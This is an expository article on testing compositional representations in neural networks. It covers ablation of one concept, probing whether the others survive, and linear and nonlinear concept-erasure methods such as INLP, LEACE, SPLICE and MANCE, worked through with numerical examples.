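# Removing one constituent of a composite representation in a neural network and testing whether the others survive

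## What it means to remove one part of a composite representation

Neural networks represent what they process as lists of numbers, and one list often encodes several concepts. A network that receives a picture of a red circle may encode the colour and the shape in the same few hundred numbers. Such a list is a composite representation, and the concepts in it, here *red* and *circle*, are its constituents. Researchers can try to delete one constituent, the target, and then measure whether the others survive. They call this deletion an ablation.

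The result bears on an old dispute in philosophy and cognitive science over whether a network builds its representation of a red circle from reusable parts or holds it as one undivided thing. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turned the deletion into an explicit pass-or-fail test, with logic taken from conditions for concepts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1998.

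### A red circle as a list of numbers

A neural network processes its input in stages, or layers, and the list of numbers it computes at one layer for one input is an activation vector. A concept usually spreads over many of these numbers, and each number helps to encode many concepts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical account of how to explain networks, treats this overlap as typical. The overlap makes it harder to remove the colour from a network's representation of a red circle than from a database record, where colour and shape have separate fields and anyone can blank one without changing the other.

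Researchers therefore look for a concept along a direction, which is described by a list of weights, one for each number in the vector. To find how far a vector extends along that direction, they multiply each number by its weight and add up the results. This calculation is called the dot product. The table below shows it for an invented network with only two numbers per picture.

| Picture | Activation vector | Colour score, weights (1, 1) | Shape score, weights (1, −1) | Vector after removing colour |
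|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| Red square | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | (−1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 | (1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | (−1, 1) |

The colour score always separates red from blue, but neither number does so alone. The first, for example, is 0 for both the red square and the blue circle. Removing colour means subtracting 1 from both numbers of each red picture and adding 1 to both numbers of each blue one. This makes every colour score 0 and leaves the shape scores unchanged. The red circle and the blue circle now have the same vector, which still represents a circle but not its colour.

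One direction is enough to represent two colours, but three colours may need two directions. All the vectors made by combining a set of directions form a subspace, which is a line for one direction and a plane for two. Many researchers suspect that language models store concepts in such subspaces, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), experiments that change a model's behaviour by editing its vectors give the hypothesis some empirical support.

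In a real network, nobody knows the weights for colour in advance, so researchers learn them from examples. They run many labelled pictures through the network, record the activation vectors, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector, without changing the network. A linear probe computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and picks the highest. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a linear probe tests whether a property is linearly accessible, while a probe with extra layers can also detect properties that the vector encodes nonlinearly.

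A probe's accuracy means little without comparison to chance, the accuracy of guessing without any information. Chance is 50% for two equally common colours and 33% for three equally common shapes. A colour probe that scores 50% on new pictures has therefore detected no usable colour information.

### Fodor's conditions on concepts

Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on mental representations, and he asked what concepts must be like if that is true. He gave five conditions and called them non-negotiable. In plain words:

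1. Concepts are particular things in the mind, and they act as causes and effects there.
2. They apply to things in the world, as the concept *cat* applies to cats.
3. They are constituents of thoughts and of one another, and a composite inherits its content from its parts.
4. People learn quite a lot of them.
5. Different people share them, in the strict sense of having the same concept and not just similar ones.

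The removal test comes from the condition about constituents. On Fodor's view, the concept *red circle* literally contains *red* and *circle*, and someone who has both parts and knows how to join them has nothing more to learn about what a red circle is. *Red* must also contribute the same content to *red circle* as to *red square*, or the content of the composite would not follow from its parts.

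Not every fragment of a representation counts as a constituent in this sense. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a network that stores "John loves Mary" as a set of features: John as subject, loves, Mary as object. John-as-subject and Mary-as-object form a subset of those features, but that pair is not a constituent of the sentence. Plain sets also do not record who does what. If the network adds "Bill hates Sally" to the same set, there is no way to tell from the set whether Mary is loved or hated. Lovering and Pavlick avoid this problem by using simple conjunctions, such as "red and circular", in which order does not matter. They describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions.

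*The Concept Concept* (Keil and Wilson, 2000), a review of Fodor's book, argues that simple conjunction does not cover everyday concepts very well. People expect an arctic bicycle to have studded tyres, though neither their idea of the Arctic nor their idea of a bicycle includes them. Something made only of small parts need not be small, although something made only of plastic parts must be plastic. A removal test on coloured shapes therefore covers the easiest kind of combination. Failing it would count against a network on Fodor's terms, but passing it would not show that the network can handle the harder kinds.

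### From productivity to an empty slot

Fodor argued that concepts have constituents largely to explain productivity, the capacity to form indefinitely many thoughts from a finite stock of parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Nobody stores all of these individually, so speakers must build them, and the thoughts behind them, from parts they already have.

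Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from systematicity, for readers who doubt that human thought is unbounded. Systematicity is the fact that the capacity for one thought comes with the capacity for related ones. They compare a speaker of English with a traveller who has memorised a phrase book. The traveller may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in this position. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the representations of the two thoughts "must be made of the same parts". The debate over whether neural networks can meet this standard continues, with *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) on one side and, on the other, *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), according to which the gap between networks and people is smaller than ever.

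Lovering and Pavlick derive their test from productivity. If "John" is to appear in "John loves Mary", "Joe loves John" and any number of other sentences, the representation of John cannot depend on the words around it. Removing John from "John loves Mary" should then leave "__ loves Mary", with an empty slot where John was and the rest undamaged. If removing *red* from the representation of a red circle also damages *circle*, then *circle* was partly specific to red circles, and it becomes hard to explain how the same *circle* could combine with blue, green and every other colour. This condition, in which one constituent cannot be removed without affecting another, is called entanglement.

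The weakest step in the derivation is the one from reuse to removal. Compositionality in the ordinary sense means that the parts determine the whole, which doesn't guarantee that the parts can be recovered from it. For example, the sum of 3 and 4 depends only on those numbers, but 7 could also be the sum of 2 and 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compositionality treats the backward direction as a separate principle, reverse compositionality, which requires two expressions with the same meaning to have the same structure and parts that match in meaning. Under this principle, "book thief" and "biblioklept" cannot be synonyms. Fodor defended it, and several philosophers have rejected it. A network might therefore build its composites from a fixed stock of parts but blend them so that they can't be recovered.

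Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thinking must use a composite representation once it has been formed. From "John went to the store and Mary went to the store", anyone can infer that Mary went to the store, and the simplest explanation is that the premise contains the conclusion as a part. This is a good reason to expect recoverable parts in a system that reasons, but it doesn't prove that every productive system must have them.

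An ablation tests a representation directly, whereas giving a network new combinations tests only its behaviour. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, which behaviour reveals only indirectly. Their survey includes SCAN, a benchmark of artificial commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice". Other researchers have argued that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without any structured representations. A network may also score badly despite having well-structured representations in one component, because a later component loses their benefit.

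### The two requirements and the four outcomes

The test requires that, after the ablation, probes no longer detect the target constituent but still detect all the others. When colour is removed from the red circle, probe accuracy should fall to chance on colour and stay high on shape. Each of these two requirements can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes.

| Target constituent | Remaining constituents | What the outcome suggests |
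|---|---|---|
| At chance level | Still detectable | The constituents are separable; the ablation left an empty slot |
| At chance level | Damaged | Entanglement, or an ablation that cut away too much |
| Still detectable | Still detectable | The ablation missed its target; entanglement remains an open question |
| Still detectable | Damaged | The ablation hit the wrong part of the vector; a better one might give any of the other results |

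A pass is stronger evidence than a failure, because one successful ablation shows that a constituent can be removed without damaging the others, at least as far as the probes can detect, whereas a failure may be due to the ablation method. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that their tests evaluate a whole system, including the deletion method, so the same activation vectors might fail with one method and pass with another.

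The invented network with two numbers shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a researcher tries to delete colour by setting the first number to zero. The red circle and the blue square both become (0, 0), and no probe for either colour or shape can then get more than three pictures in four right. Colour is still partly detectable and shape has become harder to detect, which is the worst outcome in the table. Yet the earlier removal, along the colour direction, separated the two perfectly. Colour and shape would be truly entangled if the network kept only a single number, high for red circles and low for everything else. No method could then remove the colour and leave the shape, because the network would never have stored them separately.

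### Reading, removing and using

People often confuse three questions about a concept in a network: whether a probe can read it, whether an ablation can remove only that concept, and whether the network uses it. Answering yes to one does not answer the others.

Reading is the easiest to establish and the easiest to overrate. A probe for a property of words can score well by memorising the words, so researchers sometimes give it random labels as a control and check that it does badly on those. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from human vision, where experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models likewise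 encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. This matters in practice because developers increasingly rely on linear probes to monitor models for toxicity or deception, as *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) notes.

In the removal test, researchers run probes on the edited vector, which shows how the vector is organised but not whether the network was using the concept. To find that out, they have to pass the same vector to whatever produces the network's answer and see what changes. Lovering and Pavlick make this a separate test, tied to Fodor's condition that concepts act as causes. If colour probes drop to chance but the system still distinguishes red circles from blue ones, its answers must depend on something the ablation left in place.

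According to Geiger and colleagues, successfully ablating the concept *dog* should make a network caption pictures of dogs badly without affecting its other captions. They liken the method to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer the function of a brain region from what an animal can no longer do after that region is damaged.

The change in behaviour after an ablation reflects both the missing part and the response of everything downstream of it, a known weakness of lesion studies in animals. Hu and colleagues recount that briefly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, because the sudden silence upsets circuits further along, but destroying the region permanently causes only a passing deficit. In neural networks, ablation can instead understate a part's role. When researchers ablate attention heads, the components of a language model that move information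 between words, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Geiger and colleagues add that an ablation can at best show that a network uses a concept, not how it uses it.

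## Methods for removing a concept from activation vectors

The removal test requires deleting one constituent that many numbers in the vector encode together. Most methods do this by projection, which removes everything in the vector along a chosen direction. They differ in which direction they remove and where the vector ends up afterwards. Either choice can make two separable constituents look entangled.

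### One projection by hand

Suppose a network represents a picture as h = (3, 1) and encodes colour along the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). This direction has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the dot product directly gives the extent of h along v:

v · h = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6

The part of h along v is therefore 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it leaves

h′ = (3 − 1.56, 1 − 2.08) = (1.44, −1.08)

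The dot product of the resulting vector with v is 0.6 × 1.44 + 0.8 × (−1.08) = 0.864 − 0.864 = 0, so nothing remains along v. The component at right angles to v, along (0.8, −0.6), is 1.8 both before and after the removal.

This is an orthogonal projection, which moves h to the nearest point with no component along v. It multiplies h by P = I − vvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Each projection removes one direction, so any other concept represented partly along that direction loses that part of its representation.

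Choosing which direction to remove is harder than removing it. The table below adapts a four-point example from *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023). Here colour is the constituent to remove and shape is the one to keep. The first number in each original vector is 1 for a circle and −1 for a square. The second number is the first number plus 1 if the shape is red, and the first number minus 1 if it is blue. The last three columns show what three methods do to these vectors.

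| Picture | Original vector | After one round of INLP | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red square | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Blue square | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. It has three steps:

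1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which all its weighted sums are zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no new classifier beats guessing the commonest label.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the information. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors, by removing the difference between words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart had fallen from 100% to 49.3%.

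INLP stops when classifiers of the kind it trained no longer succeed on the data at hand, and that is its only guarantee. It puts no useful limit on what else it deletes, as the four pictures show. The best colour classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives 1 for red and −1 for blue. Projecting out its direction, (−1, 1), puts all four vectors on a single line. Colour is still partly readable there, since a classifier that calls anything beyond (1, 1) red gets three of the four pictures right. Another round removes the line itself, and every vector becomes (0, 0).

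Colour is then gone, but so is shape, even though the first number held shape on its own from the start.

This happens because the best direction for reading a concept is generally not the direction whose removal hides it. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove this for linear regression in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*. In the example, the first number contains no information about colour, but the classifier uses it to cancel the shape in the second number. INLP then deletes part of the first number along with the colour.

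INLP also removes too many dimensions in real models. Belrose and colleagues used it to remove parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from Google's early language model BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

### Mean projection and spectral attribute removal

Mean projection finds the direction to remove without training a classifier. It averages the vectors for each value of a two-valued concept, subtracts one average from the other, and projects out the difference. In the example, the red pictures average (0, 1) and the blue ones (0, −1), so the difference lies entirely in the second number. Setting that number to zero removes colour in one step, and shape can still be read from the first number.

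*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compares a single mean projection with 35 rounds of INLP for removing gender from word vectors. Linear classifiers had similar difficulty recovering gender after either method, but mean projection disturbed the rest of the space less, with randomly chosen words keeping more of their nearest neighbours.

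Spectral attribute removal, or SAL, extends the idea to concepts with more values. In *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) compute the covariance between each number in the vector and each value of the concept. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, and is zero when they have no linear relationship. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation, to rank directions by how strongly they covary with the concept, and project out the top k.

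The user chooses k, the number of directions to remove, for example by stopping where the covariance has dropped to a small fraction of its largest value. On GloVe word embeddings, removing two directions lowered a linear classifier's accuracy on gender from 100% to 50.2%, while word-similarity scores stayed the same or rose slightly.

Both methods ignore how the numbers in a vector relate to one another. In the example, the second number held a copy of the shape as well as the colour, and mean projection deleted both. A new probe can still find shape in the first number, but any later part of the network that read shape from the second number now receives zero for every picture.

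### Adversarial removal

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues treat removal as a contest between a predictor with weights θ and a projection P that deletes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of the total loss when θ · (Px) predicts the concept

Here x is an activation vector and the loss measures the predictor's error. Training adjusts the predictor's weights to reduce this error and the projection to increase it. At the solution, the error of the best linear predictor is as large as possible. This avoids a flaw in INLP, which removes the direction that best predicts the concept instead of the one whose removal best hides it.

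RLACE looks for the projection that leaves a linear predictor least able to recover the concept. For linear regression, this problem has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction of covariance between the activations and the concept. Classification has no such solution, and the usual search methods are hard to apply because the average of two projections is generally not a projection. RLACE therefore searches over all weighted averages of projections, a set called the Fantope. It alternates between small improvements to the predictor and to the projection, moving the projection back into the set after each step. RLACE leaves the network unchanged, whereas older adversarial methods retrained it against a classifier.

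In a test on short biographies, a classifier could initially predict the subject's gender from BERT's vectors with 99.3% accuracy. After RLACE removed one direction, accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy on the person's profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to remove about 100 directions for the same effect on gender, and profession accuracy fell to 71.9%. For classification, though, there is no proof that RLACE's search has succeeded, and in a later comparison by Belrose and colleagues it reduced accuracy on the removed concept almost to chance.

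Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues applied RLACE to the raw pixels of face photographs to remove the concept of wearing glasses. The projection added something like sunglasses to every face. A linear classifier could no longer identify who had originally worn glasses, because everyone now appeared to wear them. Likewise, if a classifier's accuracy on colour falls to chance, the colour slot may be empty or may hold the same colour for every picture.

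### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, starts from an exact account of when linear removal has succeeded. Belrose and colleagues prove that the following statements are equivalent:

- The average vector is the same for every value of the concept.
- Every number in the vector has zero covariance with every value of the concept.
- No linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss.

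Convex losses include those normally used to train linear probes, such as the logistic regression loss. The core of the proof is that a linear predictor's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average vector. With a convex loss, replacing every vector in a class with the class average therefore cannot raise the expected loss. If all classes have the same average, the replaced vectors are identical, and no predictor can beat a constant guess on them. So no linear predictor can beat a constant guess on the original vectors.

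The result gives a simple condition for any method that multiplies vectors by a matrix P. If Σxz is the table of covariances between the vector x and the concept z, then P removes the concept from linear view exactly when

P Σxz = 0

Mean projection satisfies this condition, and so does SAL when it removes every direction with nonzero covariance. Both therefore have the guarantee, although their inventors had not proved it. Many other matrices satisfy the condition too. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between the old and new versions:

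r(x) = x − W⁺ Q W (x − μ)

Here μ is the average vector, W is a whitening matrix, W⁺ reverses the whitening, and Q is an orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. The calculation has five steps:

1. Subtract the average vector.
2. Whiten the result, which means stretching and squeezing the data until it varies equally in all directions and no two directions are correlated.
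3. Keep only the part that covaries with the concept.
4. Reverse the whitening.
5. Subtract the outcome from the original vector.

LEACE has a simpler form when the concept has two values. It predicts the concept by least squares, then subtracts the prediction along the line between the two class averages. In the example, the prediction is the second number minus the first. For the red circle, (1, 2), the prediction is 1, so LEACE subtracts (0, 1) and gets (1, 1). For the blue circle, (1, 0), the prediction is −1, so LEACE adds (0, 1) and also gets (1, 1). This removes colour but keeps the copy of the shape in the second number. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection.

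The condition P Σxz = 0 fixes which directions P must remove, but not the subspace where the vectors end up. An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in its target subspace, but a different target subspace may be closer. LEACE uses this freedom to keep whatever part of the deleted direction can be predicted from the rest of the vector. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same matrix is best however one weights the vector's components when measuring distance.

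They then removed part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, refitting LEACE at each layer because erasing information at one layer changes the input to later layers. LEACE raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. SAL raised it to 3.24, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Using SAL alone would therefore have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

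The choice of method can also change the layer at which a concept seems to matter most. When the researchers edited one layer of BERT at a time, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a vector, and in some models the vectors grew until the calculation failed. Blending LEACE with SAL fixed this without losing the guarantee. However, the guarantee does not cover ranking. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear score can still carry information about ranking when the class averages are equal, so a test that measures how often a red picture outscores a blue one may still find a difference.

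LEACE protects the other constituents only indirectly, by keeping the overall change small, and a small change can still damage them. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, use LEACE to measure this damage. They score how well a probe reads one concept, erase another concept, and score the first again. If erasing colour lowers the score for shape from 0.8 to 0.6, the interference is 25%.

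### Holding a second concept fixed

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add explicit protection for one other concept. They named their method SPLICE, though later papers call it SPLINCE. It makes the smallest change that satisfies two constraints:

P Σxz = 0 and P Σxy = Σxy

The first constraint requires removing the concept z, as in LEACE. The second requires keeping the covariance between the vector and another label, y, unchanged. With colour as z and shape as y, the covariances in the four-picture example are (0, 1) for colour and (1, 1) for shape. LEACE turns any vector (a, b) into (a, a), so it sends (0, 1) to zero and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, already meeting both constraints. Mean projection turns (1, 1) into (1, 0), so it fails the second.

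LEACE and SPLICE agree only when the colour and shape directions are at right angles after whitening. They tend to differ when the two labels are correlated in the data, for example when most of the circles are red.

A solution exists if, after whitening, the directions that covary with the target and those that covary with the protected label share only the zero vector. For two binary concepts, this means their covariance directions must not be parallel. If shape had covariances (0, 2), for instance, no matrix could send (0, 1) to zero and leave (0, 2) unchanged, because (0, 2) is twice (0, 1). Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove in *Hidden, Not Deleted* that when the directions are almost parallel, a solution exists but greatly magnifies some vectors.

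When the condition holds, the solution is

P = W⁺ V (UᵀV)⁻¹ Uᵀ W

The columns of U span the whitened directions that do not covary with the target. The columns of V span the directions that covary with the protected label and those unrelated to either concept. LEACE has the same form with U in place of V, so the two methods differ only in the subspace that contains the edited vectors.

For some purposes, this difference doesn't matter. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two methods erase the same subspace, a new linear classifier trained on the edited vectors makes the same predictions with either method, provided that the training problem has a single best solution and no regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small). The classifier can adjust its weights to compensate because an invertible map connects the two sets of edited vectors. In the example, mean projection leaves circles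 at (1, 0) and LEACE leaves them at (1, 1). Weights of (1, 0) distinguish shape after mean projection, and weights of (0.5, 0.5) give the same scores after LEACE.

A removal test that trains new, unregularised linear probes therefore cannot distinguish SAL, LEACE and SPLICE. If a shape probe fails after one of them, it will fail after the others, even though SPLICE preserves the covariance between the activations and shape.

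The difference between mean projection and LEACE matters when the later layers are frozen, as they must be to learn how the existing network uses its vectors. Suppose the next layer reads shape from the second number only. After mean projection, it receives 0 for every picture and cannot distinguish circles from squares. After LEACE, it receives 1 for circles and −1 for squares. The difference also matters under regularisation, which penalises the larger weights that could otherwise compensate for it.

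In a test on frozen layers, Holstege and colleagues removed gender stereotypes from the last layer of Llama models while trying to preserve factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how strongly each kind of information shifted the odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score multiplied the odds by 3.59 before the removal, and all three methods reduced this factor to between 0.79 and 0.85.

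The factual multiplier fell from 15.71 to 5.90 with SAL and to 12.14 with LEACE, but rose to 24.27 with SPLICE. In Llama 3 8B, it fell from 19.02 to 13.43 with SPLICE and to 7.68 with LEACE. Keeping the covariance fixed therefore helped protect the factual information, but the model's use of that information still changed. The authors add that SPLICE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers, and that they have no theory of when it should outperform LEACE.

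### Why the number of INLP rounds is not a property of the concept

INLP removes directions until linear classifiers can no longer detect a concept, but the number of rounds this takes can be larger than the number of dimensions the concept occupies. *Null It Out* describes gender in word vectors as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions, but RLACE later hid it from linear classifiers by removing a single direction.

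*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong et al., 2026) proves that the number of rounds needed to erase a concept depends on the choice of coordinates. In the example of the four pictures, subtracting the first number from the second changes the red circle from (1, 2) to (1, 1) and the blue circle from (1, 0) to (1, −1). This loses no information, since adding the first number back restores the original. Colour is now encoded only in the second number, so INLP removes it in one round without affecting shape, whereas in the original coordinates it took two rounds and erased shape as well.

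The proof uses vectors (S + aN, N), where S determines the concept, N is unrelated noise and a sets how much the two mix. Removing one direction is always enough to hide the concept. INLP stops after one round when a = 0 and after two otherwise. When the concept consists of two quantities, the number of directions removed rises from two to four, which is the entire space.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether the effect holds with ordinary training and a practical stopping rule. With 4,000 examples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a between 0.5 and 2, it ran for at least two rounds in all 20 runs at each setting. With weak mixing (a = 0.25), it also stopped after one round, because what remained was too weak to pass the threshold.

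INLP's count of directions becomes stable if the procedure measures lengths and angles using the data's covariance, as whitening does, and adjusts the training penalty to match. In a test with eight-dimensional vectors and a concept that needed two directions, the ordinary count rose from two to eight under every mixing tried, while the covariance-based count was two in every trial. A high INLP count is therefore poor evidence that a concept is spread across many directions in a network.

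### Nonlinear traces and MANCE

All the methods so far target linear classifiers, but a nonlinear classifier can sometimes detect a concept that linear ones cannot. Suppose the first number is again 1 for circles and −1 for squares, while the second is 1 for red circles and blue squares and −1 for blue circles and red squares. The red pictures are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the blue ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each colour's vectors average to (0, 0), so the covariance with colour is already zero and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for every red picture and −1 for every blue one, and a probe with an extra layer can learn this rule. Deleting the second number would remove the colour and keep the shape, but a method based on covariance leaves that number in place.

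Linear removal methods often leave traces of a concept that nonlinear classifiers can recover. After 35 rounds of INLP had reduced linear accuracy on gender to chance, a small neural network still recovered it from the word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. After RLACE, nonlinear classifiers scored above 90%. The later layers of a network are also nonlinear, so in a removal test they may still use a concept that linear probes can't detect.

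One early response was to apply linear erasure in a larger space of features computed from the original numbers, such as their products. Shao and colleagues proposed a version of SAL that does this, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) did the same for the adversarial contest. Protection in one set of computed features has not transferred well to others. *Shielded Representations* (2023) used a different method, IGBP, which repeatedly trains a neural probe and moves each vector to the probe's decision boundary.

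Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, also follow a neural probe but restrict where the vectors can go. Their hypothesis is that the vectors a network produces from natural inputs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. Edits that stay near the surface should do less damage to other concepts. Each round of MANCE works as follows:

1. Take a probe with a hidden layer that predicts the target concept, retrained every eight rounds to pick up traces the earlier edits left behind.
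2. For each vector, find the direction of change that most affects the probe's prediction.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and work out the main directions in which they vary. These approximate the surface at that point.
4. Keep only the part of the change that lies along those directions, with more weight on the ones in which the neighbours vary most.
5. Remove the vector's extent along the resulting direction, but limit the move to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbours.

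A variant called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the vectors' spread differs most between the two classes. This extra step targets patterns like the invented one above, where red pictures lie along one diagonal and blue pictures along the other. But the vectors in that example have only two numbers, so removing two directions would delete the shape too.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings, 39 with language models and 80 with images. They defined leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. They compared methods at equal levels of damage, measured as the drop in accuracy on a control concept such as profession. The table gives average leakage for the language models when this drop was at most one percentage point.

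| Method | Leakage alone (points) | Leakage with MANCE added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| IGBP | 11.5 | 1.6 |

MANCE++ left 1.6 points of leakage at this limit and 0.0 when the control concept could lose three points or more. Obliviator, the strongest earlier nonlinear method, left 4.3 points at the strictest limit and 2.7 at the loosest, which allowed a ten-point drop. The restriction to the surface seems to account for much of the gain. A version of MANCE++ without it, taking steps of similar size, left 5.7 to 10.0 points and often did too much damage to qualify.

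The averages somewhat overstate the method's performance. They omit settings in which it exceeded the damage limit, which for MANCE++ at one point was six of the 39. The researchers also chose each method's best round by its score on the test data, which cannot help a one-step method like LEACE.

Gender was the hardest concept to remove from the language models because it correlates with profession, which served as the control. MANCE++ reduced gender accuracy to chance in three of 13 models when profession accuracy could fall by at most one point, and in 12 when it could fall by up to five. Some loss of profession accuracy is expected even if the network stores the two concepts separately, since a person's gender is a clue to their profession.

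MANCE is also slow, taking about eight minutes in a test where LEACE took seconds, and it has no proof like LEACE's. Its results show that one kind of nonlinear probe fails, but a different probe might still succeed. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can do much better in general. In the worst case, a network could store a concept like an encrypted message, which no practical probe could read and no eraser could reliably find.

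## When one direction can be removed without damaging another

When a linear method removes one constituent, the damage to another depends on the angle between their directions. When many constituents share a small space, a linear method may be unable to remove one without harming the rest.

### Two directions at an angle

Suppose a network represents constituent A along a unit vector u and constituent B along a unit vector v. Their dot product, ρ = u · v, is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the directions are at right angles, 1 when they are identical and −1 when they are opposite.

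Removing B by orthogonal projection turns A's direction into u − ρv, whose squared length is

‖u − ρv‖² = 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ²

For example, suppose B's direction is v = (1, 0) and A's is u = (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Removing B sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves A with (0, 0.8), which has 64% of its original squared length.

An oblique projection can send v to zero and leave A unchanged. It moves (0, 1) to (0.75, 1), so A's direction, 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1), maps to 0.8 × (0.75, 1) = (0.6, 0.8), which is the same direction as before. But the projection also stretches (0, 1) from length 1 to length 1.25, and it amplifies anything else the network encodes there, including noise, by the same factor.

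Samanta and colleagues prove that every linear map has to pay this cost. Write A's direction as u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²) s, where s has length 1 and is at right angles to v. If a map P sends v to zero and leaves u unchanged, then √(1 − ρ²) Ps = u. Since u has length 1, P must stretch s by a factor of

1 / √(1 − ρ²)

The best map stretches no vector by more than this.

| Cosine ρ | A's squared length after orthogonal removal of B | Minimum stretching if A stays exactly the same |
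|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 (none) |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 3.20 |
| 1 or −1 | 0% | Impossible |

In the last row, both constituents lie on a single line, so no linear map can separate them. At ρ = 0.95, a linear map can separate them, but if it removes B completely and lengthens no vector, it must shift A's direction by at least 69% of its length.

Stretching restores A's old length but doesn't make A easier to detect. At ρ = 0.6, orthogonal removal leaves a signal of 0.8 and the same noise as before along (0, 1). The oblique map leaves a signal of 1 but multiplies the noise by 1.25, so the signal-to-noise ratio is the same. This fits the proof by Holstege and colleagues that new linear probes do equally well after either kind of projection. Without noise, a new probe could read A perfectly at every ρ except 1 and −1.

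### Why networks let directions overlap

A network with only two constituents could put them at right angles, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. Many networks appear to represent more than m features (properties of the input that each have their own direction), which researchers call superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that a language model must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) in vectors of at most a few thousand numbers.

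Some overlap is then unavoidable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, give the standard limit, called the Welch bound. Among d directions in m dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

For 16 features in 4 dimensions, this is √(12/60), or about 0.45.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed when a network represents features in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. When most features were present in every input, the networks represented the most important ones at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was usually absent, the networks represented more of them, often as pairs pointing in opposite directions.

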